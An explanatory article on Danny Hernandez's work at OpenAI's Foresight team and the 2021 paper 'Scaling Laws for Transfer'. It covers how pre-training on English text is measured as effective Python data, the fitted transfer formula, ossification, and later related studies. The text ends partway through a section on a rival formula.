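# Danny Hernandez and "Scaling Laws for Transfer" at OpenAI

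## Where the paper came from: OpenAI's Foresight team and the measurement of AI progress

Danny Hernandez is an AI researcher who has published measurements of the computing power, algorithms and data that go into progress in machine learning. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues published their study of data, *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, in February 2021. They measured how much a language model's earlier training on English text helps it learn the programming language Python, and expressed the benefit in characters of Python code. A simple formula fitted their measurements as long as the Python dataset was small. They did the work at OpenAI, which had released the language model GPT-3 the year before.

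### Basic concepts

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or fragments of words. The model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers who study scaling usually write the number of parameters as N and leave out the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens and their positions into numbers, because the trends are cleaner without them.

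Training lowers the model's loss, which is its average prediction error. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39. Researchers average these losses over held-out text, which the model did not train on.

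Training from scratch starts from random parameters and uses only the data one cares about. The alternative is to pre-train a model in a large training run on plentiful data, such as web text, and then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller dataset of the target kind. Transfer is whatever pre-training contributes to performance on the target data.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates loss to model size, data or compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Most scaling laws are power laws, in which doubling one quantity always multiplies the other by the same factor. For example, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that doubling a model's parameters multiplied its loss by about 0.95 when data was plentiful. At that rate, a loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.85 after one doubling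 and to about 2.71 after two, with each doubling reducing the loss slightly less than the one before. The points form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so researchers can measure small models and extend the line to estimate the loss of larger ones.

### The Foresight team

Hernandez worked on OpenAI's Foresight team. He first worked on forecasting as a data scientist at the streaming company Twitch, where he built exercises that taught colleagues to assign reliable probabilities to their predictions. He then did similar work for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He described the Foresight team in May 2020 in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* by Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), an interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours.

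He said the team aimed to understand the science underlying machine learning and the field's large-scale trends, in order to inform the decisions of researchers, policymakers, companies and people considering whether to work on AI. The rest of the field, he said, usually aims to beat the best existing score on some task. He attributed the difference partly to background, since the team was "mostly ex-physicists and physicists just want to understand things." Tom Henighan, who later co-authored the transfer paper, was the experimental physicist among them.

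OpenAI counted Foresight among its safety teams. The others included Reflection, which worked on making AI systems respond well to human feedback, and Clarity, which tried to make the inner workings of neural networks understandable. Foresight's connection to safety was less direct. Hernandez argued that better prediction makes an organization both safer and more capable, and he did not think anyone could fully separate safety from capability.

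Jack Clark, then OpenAI's head of policy, was urging governments to measure AI progress themselves. Foresight tried to supply examples of such measurements, hoping governments would take some of them over, and answered the policy team's technical questions. Clark and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had both testified before congressional committees, so Foresight's results could reach lawmakers through them.

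This work drew on Hernandez's view that people who discussed AI's present abilities and people who discussed its future ones often talked past each other, and that measurement could give them common ground. He told Koehler and colleagues that one of the most reliable ways to forecast is to extend a line or curve and have some intuition for what would stop it. He also found the pooled judgment of skilled forecasters compelling, but most audiences accept an extended trend more readily. His main example was Moore's law, the long-running improvement in the price and density of computer chips, because someone in the 1960s who trusted that trend could have foreseen smartphones.

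The approach depends on measuring something that matters. A company can track its revenue and costs, but Hernandez said AI progress was one of the fuzzier things he had ever tried to measure. He thought the best argument that progress was slow is that researchers mostly measure it on problems other than the most important ones. He advised giving some weight to both the fast and the slow view.

### Measuring compute, then algorithms

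Hernandez's first project at OpenAI was a study of compute with Dario Amodei, published in 2018 as "AI and Compute". OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the current version of that post, starts from the premise that algorithmic innovation, data and compute drive AI progress. Hernandez and Amodei measured compute first because algorithms and data are hard to track, while anyone with enough detail about a training run can count its operations.

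They estimated training compute in two ways. If a publication described the network fully, they multiplied the operations needed for one training example by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, assuming that the chips ran at about a third of their theoretical capacity. For AlexNet, the image classifier that set off interest in neural networks in 2012, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day.) They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which was accurate enough because the compute in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. It doubled every 3.4 months, compared with roughly every two years before 2012.

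OpenAI named cost and the physical limits of chips as things that might stop the trend. Researchers had driven most of the growth by paying to use more chips at once, which cannot go on indefinitely. OpenAI still thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon.

Hernandez said in the interview that once compute had been measured, the uncertainty lay in the other two inputs. He turned to algorithms with his OpenAI colleague Tom Brown. Researchers usually report algorithmic progress as a new best score, such as one more percentage point of accuracy. These scores are hard to add up because they come in different units and mix the effects of better methods and more compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) held performance fixed and counted the compute needed to reach it. They borrowed this approach from classical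 computer science, where a better sorting algorithm is one that sorts the same list in fewer steps.

The fixed level was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, where its five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained a series of later networks on the same images and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet. By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the data, and each pass took half the operations. The required compute had halved every 16 months over seven years, while Moore's law would have cut the cost 11-fold in that time.

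In the May 2020 interview, Hernandez gave the gain as 25-fold, an earlier figure that matches the paper's entry for ShuffleNet v2, a 2018 network.

The figure of 44 depends partly on how long AlexNet was originally trained. Its creators ran 90 passes, well past the point of diminishing returns. If they had stopped after 62, with almost the same accuracy, the gain would have been 30. The result also concerns only one task. In its post on the study, OpenAI reported a faster gain in translation, where the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, surpassed an earlier system three years later with 61 times less compute. The authors did not know how far either rate would generalize.

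Because the gains multiply, Hernandez and Brown could combine the two studies. Compute increased 300,000-fold and each unit went 25 times as far, so effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Both trends are now out of date. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier language models was growing roughly fivefold a year and their algorithmic efficiency roughly threefold a year.

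### Why data came next

That left data. When Koehler and colleagues asked what else might change his view of AI progress, Hernandez named sample efficiency, the amount of experience a system needs to learn something, as "one of the most interesting things to keep watching." Game-playing systems needed thousands of human lifetimes of practice. For some problems only ten or a hundred examples exist, so a system that needs millions is useless there. He compared such a system to a new co-worker who has to see everything a thousand times. He suggested that the most interesting progress in data might come from needing less of it, without any larger datasets. He had a way of thinking about the question but said he had few trends to show.

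The first sentence of "Scaling Laws for Transfer" lists algorithmic innovation, compute and data as the three drivers of AI, citing Hernandez's earlier studies for algorithms and compute but nothing for data. Hernandez and colleagues then observe that people learn new tasks quickly partly because they draw on past experience, and propose that the savings from transfer might be a useful way to characterize data. They use the same method as "AI and Efficiency" but measure data instead of compute. They hold performance and model size fixed, and count how much Python a model without pre-training would need to match a pre-trained one.

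### The scaling laws it built on

A count of this kind is useful for forecasting only if it changes regularly with scale. The Foresight team had reason to expect that it would. Kaplan and colleagues had trained Transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text, and they found that one equation described the loss across nearly all of these runs:

L(N, D) = ((N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D)^α_D

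Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the size of the dataset in tokens. The other four symbols are fitted constants: α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. The first term inside the outer parentheses is the penalty for a small model, and the second is the penalty for a small dataset. The second term vanishes with unlimited data, leaving a power law in model size alone, and the first vanishes with unlimited model size, leaving a power law in data alone.

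When model size and data are both finite, the larger penalty mostly determines the loss. According to the equation, increasing a model from 100 million to 1 billion parameters lowers the loss from 2.77 to 2.37 with 22 billion tokens of training data, but only from 3.28 to 3.22 with a hundredth of that data. A bigger model therefore does little to make up for a shortage of data, at least when training starts from scratch. The transfer experiments tested whether pre-training changes that.

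Kaplan and colleagues had also looked at transfer in a limited way. They took models trained on web text and measured their loss on books and Wikipedia. The loss was higher than on web text by a roughly constant amount, and both losses fell together as the models grew. This was encouraging, but all the data was ordinary prose, and the test didn't include fine-tuning.

Later in 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for images, video, paired images and text, and mathematics problems in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. Their formula adds a constant to the power law to represent the part of the loss that scale cannot remove. In an experiment similar in design to the transfer paper, they fine-tuned image-generation models to classify ImageNet pictures and compared them with identical networks trained on classification from scratch. Pre-training helped the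 large models a great deal but made almost no difference to the small ones. They reported this benefit as lower loss and fewer errors, but did not convert it into an amount of data.

Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times more tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded instead that size and data should grow in equal proportion, or a little over threefold each. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made during training. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than necessary. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model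 that outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute budget. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other groups have since replicated the equal-growth result. The transfer paper compares models of equal size, each trained until it stops improving, so its central comparison does not depend on how a compute budget should be divided.

### Who wrote the transfer paper

Hernandez led the project and did most of the experiments, analysis and writing. Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, contributed to the analysis and advised from the start. Henighan maintained the underlying code and helped with engineering problems. Sam McCandlish oversaw the work, helped formulate it and generated the dataset. Kaplan and McCandlish had also led both 2020 scaling-law studies.

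All four later worked at Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. The paper gives no dates for their moves, but a footnote attaches the words "Work performed at OpenAI" to the names of Kaplan, Henighan and McCandlish, and not to that of Hernandez. Authors usually add such a note after changing employers, which suggests that those three had left OpenAI by the time the paper appeared.

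## How effective data transferred is measured, and the formula that fits it

### The experiment

Hernandez and colleagues trained Transformers in three ways and tested them all on the same held-out Python. They trained some models from scratch on Python alone, pre-trained others on English text before fine-tuning them on Python, and pre-trained the rest on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages before the same fine-tuning. They varied both the number of parameters and the amount of Python over four orders of magnitude.

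The Python data came from public code repositories on GitHub and totaled 22 billion characters, of which the authors kept 3% for testing. The other code totaled 240 billion characters, about two-thirds of it C, Java, JavaScript and C++. The text was a mix of web pages, English Wikipedia and books, and the authors give its size as 24 billion characters. That figure is puzzling because the mix included WebText2, a web dataset that Kaplan and colleagues had measured at 96 gigabytes and 23 billion tokens by itself. Either the authors used only part of WebText2 or they wrote "characters" when they meant "tokens".

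The uncertainty does not affect the measurements of transfer, because every model pre-trained on text used the same text. But the 2021 study did not explore how transfer depends on the amount of pre-training data, as Barnett (2024) notes in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*. The formula has no term for that amount, so the fitted constants include its effect.

A model trained repeatedly on a small dataset eventually memorizes it, and its loss on held-out data starts to rise. Hernandez and his coauthors used early stopping and recorded the lowest held-out loss before that rise, so each result is the best that a model of a given size achieved with a given amount of Python.

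Hernandez and his colleagues took most of their training settings from the earlier work on English text and did not tune them for code or for fine-tuning. The lack of tuning matters most for the smallest datasets. A batch, the data a model processes between adjustments to its parameters, contained 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 524,000 tokens, while the smallest dataset had 100,000. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 3,000 steps, and training on small datasets ended before this warm-up finished. They acknowledge that the schedule could have influenced their results, but they tried other learning rates for a few of the larger models on small datasets and saw no improvement.

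### Reading transfer off two loss curves

To measure transfer for one model size, the authors compared two curves of loss against the amount of Python, one for models trained from scratch and one for pre-trained models. When Python is scarce, the pre-trained curve is lower. The measurement starts on that curve at the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, D_F, and moves horizontally to the right until it meets the from-scratch curve. The amount of Python at that point is the total effective data, D_E. Subtracting the Python that the pre-trained model really used leaves the effective data transferred, D_T:

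D_T = D_E − D_F

The effective data multiplier is D_E / D_F. Suppose a model fine-tuned on 1 million characters has the same loss as a model of equal size trained from scratch on 50 million. Then D_E is 50 million, D_T is 49 million and the multiplier is 50.

D_T is always measured against a from-scratch model with the same number of parameters, so each model size has its own from-scratch curve. For a billion-parameter model, D_T is the extra Python that a billion-parameter model trained from scratch would need to reach the same loss. A smaller or larger model might need a different amount.

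This comparison also explains why D_T grows with model size. As the number of parameters increased with the amount of Python fixed, the from-scratch models' loss stopped falling once data became the constraint. The pre-trained models kept improving, though more slowly than they would have with plentiful Python. A larger from-scratch model therefore needs more additional Python to match its pre-trained counterpart.

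That limit depends on how well the from-scratch models are tuned. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on a fixed 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and so discourages memorization. The best values for the largest models were about 30 times the standard one, and with them the loss fell steadily as models grew. If the from-scratch Python models gained as much from such tuning, they would need less data to match the pre-trained ones, and D_T would be smaller. The pre-trained models might also benefit, so the net effect is uncertain.

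Researchers still use effective data transferred. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) adds each domain's own data to the effective data transferred from other domains to choose a mix of fine-tuning data. It models the transferred part as a power law in the amount of data from those other domains, a quantity that the 2021 experiments held constant.

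### From straight lines to a formula

Hernandez and colleagues first plotted effective data directly and got somewhat noisy lines. They got a cleaner pattern by plotting the share of total effective data that came from pre-training, D_T / (D_F + D_T), on a logit scale. The logit of a share p is the logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p). When Python is scarce, most of these shares are close to 1, and the logit scale spreads them out. For example, shares of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost the same on an ordinary axis, but their odds differ about tenfold.

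On this scale, the results for each amount of Python formed a straight line against the logarithm of model size, and all the lines had about the same slope. The authors described each line with one equation:

D_T / (D_F + D_T) = 1 / (1 + (N* / N)^0.38)

Here N* is the model size at which pre-training supplies half of the total effective data. It is the only number that changes from line to line. Hernandez and his co-authors then fitted a second relationship, between N* and D_F, giving each dataset size equal weight. They called this procedure "fitting the fits".

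The formula for D_T follows from a little algebra. The odds of the share are D_T / D_F, so the equation above is the same as D_T / D_F = (N / N*)^0.38. If N* is a power of D_F, the right-hand side is a product of powers of N and D_F. Multiplying both sides by D_F gives

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

The three constants are the transfer coefficients. The authors estimated them separately for the two kinds of pre-training.

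| Pre-training data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.9 × 10^4 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 2.1 × 10^5 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

The formula fits well across four orders of magnitude in model size and three in the amount of Python data, but only in the low-data regime. "Scaling Laws for Transfer" defines that regime as fine-tuning on at most 10% of the Python data that would bring a model of the same size within about 1% of its best possible loss.

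### A worked example and its precision

The paper illustrates the method with a 40-million-parameter model that pre-trained on text and then fine-tuned on 3 × 10^5 characters of Python. With the coefficients for text, D_F^0.18 is 9.68 and N^0.38 is 774, so

D_T = 19,000 × 9.68 × 774 ≈ 1.4 × 10^8 characters

That is about 475 times D_F. For the same case, "Scaling Laws for Transfer" gives a D_T of approximately 1,000 times D_F, or 3 × 10^8 characters, read from its graph. Rounding in the published coefficients could explain a difference of about 20%, but not a factor of two. The rest must come from a loose reading of the graph or from a point some distance from the fitted surface.

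A gap of this size is not surprising, because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in data. If Python behaves like the web text that Kaplan and colleagues studied, doubling the data lowers the loss of a data-limited model by only about 6%. Any error in the loss therefore becomes a much larger error in D_T, especially where the from-scratch curve is nearly flat. It seems reasonable to trust a single value of D_T to within a factor of about two, and to put more weight on how D_T changes across the experiments.

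D_T depends on how the models are trained as well as on the pair of datasets, and training choices can matter more than errors of fit. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, used a similar measurement on 150-million-parameter models with 4 million tokens of target data. They fitted a curve to the loss of a reference method at several amounts of data and used it to convert the losses of other methods into effective data. For code, replacing separate learning-rate schedules for pre-training and fine-tuning with one continuous schedule that dropped sharply at the end multiplied the effective data by 9.9, with the same target data. Hernandez and colleagues had expected details of this kind to matter less than the amount of fine-tuning data or the choice of pre-training data.

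### What the constants mean

The exponent β gives the effect of model size. At 0.38, a model with ten times the parameters gets 2.4 times as much effective data from the same pre-training text and the same Python. Because β was identical for both kinds of pre-training, Hernandez and his coauthors concluded that it appears to depend only on the model architecture and the target data. They hypothesized that it measures how well the architecture generalizes on the target. The evidence for this is thin, because they compared only two pre-training mixes, one of which was half text, and never changed the architecture or the target.

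The exponent α describes how D_T changes with the amount of fine-tuning data. "Scaling Laws for Transfer" interprets it as a measure of how close the pre-training data is to the target, with a smaller α meaning closer. If α were 0, pre-training would be worth a fixed quantity of Python however much more Python the model saw, as one would expect if the pre-training data had contained that much Python. If α were 1, pre-training would contribute nothing without fine-tuning data and would multiply whatever Python was available by a constant. The values of 0.18 for text and 0.096 for the mix with code are both near 0.

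Hernandez and his colleagues call this proximity directed, because transfer from English to Python may not equal transfer from Python to English. They measured only the first direction, but later work found asymmetric transfer between programming languages. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on 64 billion tokens of one language plus 64 billion of another, and compared them with models that saw the first language's data twice. Adding Python lowered the loss on Java by 0.054, while adding Java lowered the loss on Python by only 0.010. Adding any of the other five languages slightly raised the loss on Python. Because the study mixed the languages in a single training run, its results illustrate the asymmetry but don't give values of α.

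Comparing the two pre-training datasets requires both α and k. The mix of text and code has a smaller α than text alone, so its D_T grows more slowly as Python is added, but its k is 11 times as large, so it starts from a much higher level. Under the formula, the mix's D_T is 11 times that of text at a single character of Python, 3.8 times at 3 × 10^5 characters and 2.4 times at 10^8. Text would overtake it only at about 2.6 trillion characters, more than 100 times the Python available for the experiments and far outside the low-data regime.

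The value of k also depends on the unit of data, so counting tokens instead of characters would change k but neither exponent. Hernandez and colleagues described the roughly tenfold advantage with almost no Python as modest, since half of the pre-training data was code. They concluded that training on Python itself is much better than training on other programming languages.

### Trading parameters for data

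Dividing the formula by D_F gives the multiplier:

D_E / D_F = 1 + k × N^β / D_F^(1 − α)

Since α is less than 1, D_T grows by a smaller factor than D_F, and the multiplier shrinks as the Python dataset grows. For models pre-trained on text, ten times more Python raises D_T by a factor of only 1.5, so the ratio of D_T to D_F falls by a factor of 6.6. The formula gives the 40-million-parameter model a multiplier of about 476 with 3 × 10^5 characters of Python, 73 with ten times as many and 12 with a hundred times as many.

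The same formula shows how parameters trade off against fine-tuning data. Multiplying the parameters by 10 multiplies D_T by 10^0.38, or 2.4, while multiplying the Python data by 100 multiplies D_T by 100^0.18, or 2.3. A tenfold larger model therefore increases D_T about as much as a hundredfold larger Python dataset. "Scaling Laws for Transfer" gets the round figure of 100 by treating β as twice α, while the unrounded exponents give 129. The paper suggests that a developer could estimate the exponents from a few cheap runs and then decide whether to collect more data or use a larger model.

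The exchange rate equates amounts of effective data, but two models of different sizes can have the same effective data and different losses. The rate depends heavily on α. With the coefficients for text and code, ten times the parameters would be worth about 9,000 times the Python, a wider range than the formula was fitted on. For the 40-million-parameter model, that much Python would exceed the data transferred, which violates the assumption that the model is in the low-data regime.

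Other tasks can have quite different rates. In *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, Fu and Zhan (2026) fine-tuned models from the BERT family to match search queries with relevant passages. They used 35 combinations of model size and data, from 5,000 to 320,000 training examples. The lowest loss fell with the 0.16 power of parameters and the 0.21 power of data. At those exponents, a tenfold larger model is worth about six times the data. Their models and training objective differ from those of the Python study, so the result does not contradict it, but the 10-for-100 rate does not apply to all fine-tuning.

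### Compute, with pre-training left out

Hernandez and colleagues also compared how much compute fine-tuning and training from scratch needed. With 3 × 10^8 characters of Python, fine-tuning reached a lower loss for the same compute, and the gap widened as models grew. With about 30 times more Python, the two methods' best results for a given amount of compute were similar. Even then, fine-tuning runs stayed close to the best achievable loss for most of their length, while from-scratch runs did so only briefly.

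This comparison leaves out the compute used for pre-training. That is reasonable for someone who fine-tunes an existing model such as GPT-3, since another organization has already done the pre-training, but it would mislead someone who had to do both. For a given model size, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed. The paper gives a figure of 24 billion characters of text, so one pass over the text would take very roughly 80,000 times as much compute as one pass over the 3 × 10^5 characters of Python in the worked example. By the formula, the model gained the equivalent of 1.4 × 10^8 characters of Python from pre-training, or about one character for every 170 of text. Anyone who had that much Python would do better to train on it directly. The case for pre-training depends on text being plentiful and the target data being scarce.

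### Was there already Python in the text?

Web text contains some code, so the apparent transfer from English might have come from Python that the models had already seen. Without any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text dataset. If 0.3% of the text was Python, that could explain the result without any transfer from English.

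To test whether stray Python in the text explained the result, Hernandez and his coauthors added a known 0.3% of Python to the pre-training data and measured the change, without trying to count the Python already there. If stray Python were the explanation, the addition would have doubled the total amount of Python and so doubled the effective data. The effective data rose 4.5-fold, and they concluded that most of what they had measured was transfer from text to Python.

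The experiment rules out the simplest version of the concern, but not a subtler one. The added Python raised effective data by 3.5 times the original amount, so each character of it was worth about 3.5 characters in from-scratch training. If stray Python was worth as much, the text would have needed to be only about 0.09% Python to produce the whole original effect. Even then, more than two-thirds of the effective data would have come from something beyond the Python itself, which is consistent with the paper's conclusion. But the English text might have helped mainly by making a small amount of Python more useful, and the experiment cannot show how much a model would learn about Python from text that contained none.

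## Where the formula breaks down, and what tests on other data found

Outside the low-data regime the formula fits less well, and for the smallest models pre-training eventually does harm.

### Large fine-tuning sets

Hernandez and colleagues judged the size of a dataset against D(N), the amount of Python beyond which unlimited data would lower the loss of a model with N parameters by only 1%. The full dataset of 22 billion characters stood in for unlimited Python. For each smaller dataset, they looked for the model size at which its loss curve met the curve for the full dataset, since any larger model would have done better with more data.

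To decide where two curves met, Hernandez and colleagues required the losses to agree within 1% for models trained from scratch. They accepted 5% for fine-tuned models, whose results were noisier, and called the difference a judgment call. Because loss changes slowly with data, this choice strongly affects the estimate of how much data a model needs. If Python followed the equation that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to web text, a model would need about a sixth as much data to come within 5% of its best loss as to come within 1%. The upper edge of the low-data regime, at 10% of D(N), is therefore approximate.

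Above that edge the results no longer fall on straight lines, especially for models pre-trained on the mix of text and code. Hernandez and his coauthors suspected this was partly because the loss curves for large datasets nearly overlap, which makes estimates of effective data particularly unreliable. They also suspected their limited tuning, because they believed tuning matters more when data is plentiful.

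As the dataset approached D(N), pre-training reduced the effective data. Models with 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 10^8 characters of Python. The small pre-trained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times D(N). The formula cannot produce the negative D_T in these cases because all its factors are positive. The graph that extends the fit beyond the low-data regime leaves these points out.

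The researchers called this effect ossification, because the weights seem to lose the ability to absorb new information well. In their account, pre-training gives the model a bad starting point that it has trouble leaving. The same amount of Python was enough for models that started from random weights, so a shortage of Python cannot be the cause. They compared the effect to an athlete who learns a sport late and has to overcome bad habits.

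Hernandez and his colleagues cautioned that better tuning, which they did not investigate, might let a model recover from ossification, and that large models might behave differently. They also suggested that ossification "scales predictably", but their evidence relies on noisy estimates of D(N).

### Ossification in later models

OpenAI soon ran a similar comparison at a much larger scale. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Mark Chen and colleagues described Codex, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on 159 gigabytes of Python. To their surprise, starting from a pre-trained GPT model gave no better final results than starting from scratch. They suggested that this was because the dataset was so large. The GPT-based models did learn faster, so the researchers kept that approach.

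In Codex, the benefit of pre-training disappeared, but pre-training did no harm. This is about what the transfer formula predicts. For a model with 12 billion parameters and the amount of Python used to fine-tune Codex, the coefficients for text give a D_T of about 13 billion characters, roughly a tenth of the fine-tuning data. A tenth more data would lower the loss by only about 1%. This calculation extrapolates well beyond the range over which the formula was fitted, but it means the Codex result is not evidence of ossification.

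A closer parallel comes from work on human languages. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, pre-trained models on about 400 languages and then continued training in a single language. They compared these models with others of the same size that they trained from scratch on that language. At 2 billion parameters, the fine-tuned models were ahead at first in all eight languages shown, but the from-scratch models overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens. (The main text gives the multilingual pre-training as 1 billion tokens and the appendix as 1 trillion. The appendix must be right, because a billion tokens would be fewer than 250 training steps, and the warm-up alone took 1,000.)

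This looks like ossification in a model 2,000 times larger than the 1-million-parameter ones. However, Longpre and colleagues compared the models at equal points during training, while the Python study trained each model until it stopped improving, so the fine-tuned models might have been still improving, only slowly. Longpre and colleagues had no clear hypothesis about the cause.

They also fitted a formula for the crossover, in which the compute at which training from scratch overtakes fine-tuning grows with the 1.65 power of model size. They print two values for its constant, 1,113,708 and 10,283,128. Only the smaller one agrees with their measurements. It puts the crossover for a 2-billion-parameter model at about 210 billion tokens, while the larger puts it at 1.9 trillion. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the number of tokens at the crossover grows with the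 0.65 power of model size, so a model ten times larger needs about 4.5 times as many. The equation for web text implies that D(N) grows at a similar rate, with the 0.74 power. If the crossover reflects ossification, larger models also ossify, but only with more data.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a different kind of harm, in which longer pre-training can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They tested OLMo-1B, an open language model, after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses. The version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. They called this catastrophic overtraining and traced it to parameters becoming more sensitive to any change as pre-training continues.

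Both findings show that pre-training can hurt, but the proposed mechanisms are nearly opposite. An ossified model changes too little in response to new data, while an overtrained one is too easily damaged by change. Springer and colleagues also made a different comparison, between more and less pre-training rather than between pre-training and training from scratch. Their result therefore neither confirms nor refutes ossification.

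Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay during pre-training can improve results after fine-tuning, even when it makes the pre-training loss worse, as cited in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli, 2026). This supports the caveat in the 2021 paper, "Scaling Laws for Transfer", that better tuning might have changed the outcome.

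### The missing formula for loss

Hernandez and colleagues had hoped to predict the loss of a fine-tuned model directly from its size and the amount of fine-tuning data. Their plan was to take the equation for models trained from scratch on web text and replace the dataset size D with D_T:

L ≈ ((N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / (k × D_F^α × N^β))^α_D

This requires the equation to describe models trained from scratch on Python. Hernandez and his coauthors fitted it to those runs, but the result was too poor to build on. They thought more careful tuning might have fixed the problem, or that the equation needed a different form.

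The law can therefore estimate how much Python data pre-training is worth, but not the loss the fine-tuned model will reach. To predict the loss, a developer also needs the curve for a model of the same size trained from scratch. The researchers also tried to predict results from the shapes of the learning curves, which were nearly parallel across model sizes, but the predictions were too inaccurate to be useful.

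The proposed equation still gives rough effect sizes. If the constants for web text applied to Python, doubling the parameters of a data-limited pre-trained model would lower its loss by 2.7%, about half the reduction with plentiful data. Doubling the fine-tuning data would lower it by only 1.3%.

### Other languages and tasks

The largest gap in the 2021 evidence is that Python was the only target, so Hernandez and colleagues did not know whether a power law would fit other pairs of datasets. They also tested only Transformers, and only on next-token prediction, not on supervised tasks (learning from labeled examples) or reinforcement learning (learning from rewards).

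Christina Kim tested transfer between human languages a few months later while in OpenAI's Scholars program, with feedback from Hernandez. She pre-trained six models of 3.3 million to 124 million parameters on 26 billion tokens of English web text, then fine-tuned them on German, Spanish and Chinese. At the same model size, pre-training on English replaced the most fine-tuning data for German and the least for Chinese, with Spanish in between. For a 16-million-parameter model, pre-training helped with Spanish until the fine-tuning dataset reached about 100 million tokens, but with Chinese only until about 10 million. Larger models gained more from pre-training, and the benefit shrank as the fine-tuning data grew, as with Python.

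The ranking fits the idea that transfer depends on how similar two datasets are, but the datasets differed in more than language. The Chinese text came from a question-and-answer site, and the German and Spanish text came from a general web crawl. Kim also used a tokenizer designed for English on all three, which splits Chinese into many more tokens. Kim did not estimate α, β or k, so the results support the general pattern but do not test the formula.

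Longpre and colleagues covered far more languages by training on two at once. They counted how many tokens a bilingual model needed to match the loss a monolingual model reached after 42 billion tokens. A bilingual model that needs exactly twice as many tokens has seen the same amount of the target language, so it scores zero. A positive score means the other language helped. Like effective data transferred, the score compares amounts of data at a fixed loss. They published scores for 1,444 combinations of 38 languages, but measured only 80 directly and estimated the rest from other training signals.

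English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 targets in the main comparison. Pairs with a shared script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for other pairs, so even related languages tended to interfere with each other. This is compatible with the large benefits seen for Python, because the models here had plenty of text in the target language and had to learn two languages at once. Across all pairs, the benefit in one direction had almost no correlation with the benefit in the other (r = −0.11), which supports the claim that proximity is directed.

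Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, moved to supervised tasks. They fine-tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters to translate from English into German and Chinese and to summarize news articles, with up to 25 million examples. They fitted the loss with

L = A / (X^α × D_f^β) + E

where D_f is the number of fine-tuning examples and X is either model size or the amount of pre-training data. (These α and β differ from the transfer coefficients.) Multiplying the two factors usually predicted held-out results slightly better than adding them, though adding worked better for summarization. For English to Chinese, the fit was poor at 16 billion parameters, where pre-training had been unstable.

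When Zhang and colleagues updated all the parameters, the exponent for model size ranged from 0.24 to 0.52, for pre-training data from 0.11 to 0.21 and for fine-tuning data from 0.087 to 0.15. At those values, doubling the model is worth 5 to 11 times as many fine-tuning examples, depending on the task, while doubling the pre-training data is worth about 2.5 times as many. In the Python formula, doubling the model is worth 4.3 times the data. Across the tests, a larger pre-trained model can make up for a great deal of missing data, but the rate varies. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models from scratch, so D_T cannot be calculated from their results.

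### A rival formula with a transfer gap

Six months after the Python study, Mikami and colleagues (2021) proposed a formula that accounts for the amount of pre-training. It comes from *A Scaling Law for Synthetic-to-Real Transfer*, a study of models that train on artificial images and then on real ones:

L = (A × p^−a + G) × f^−b + E

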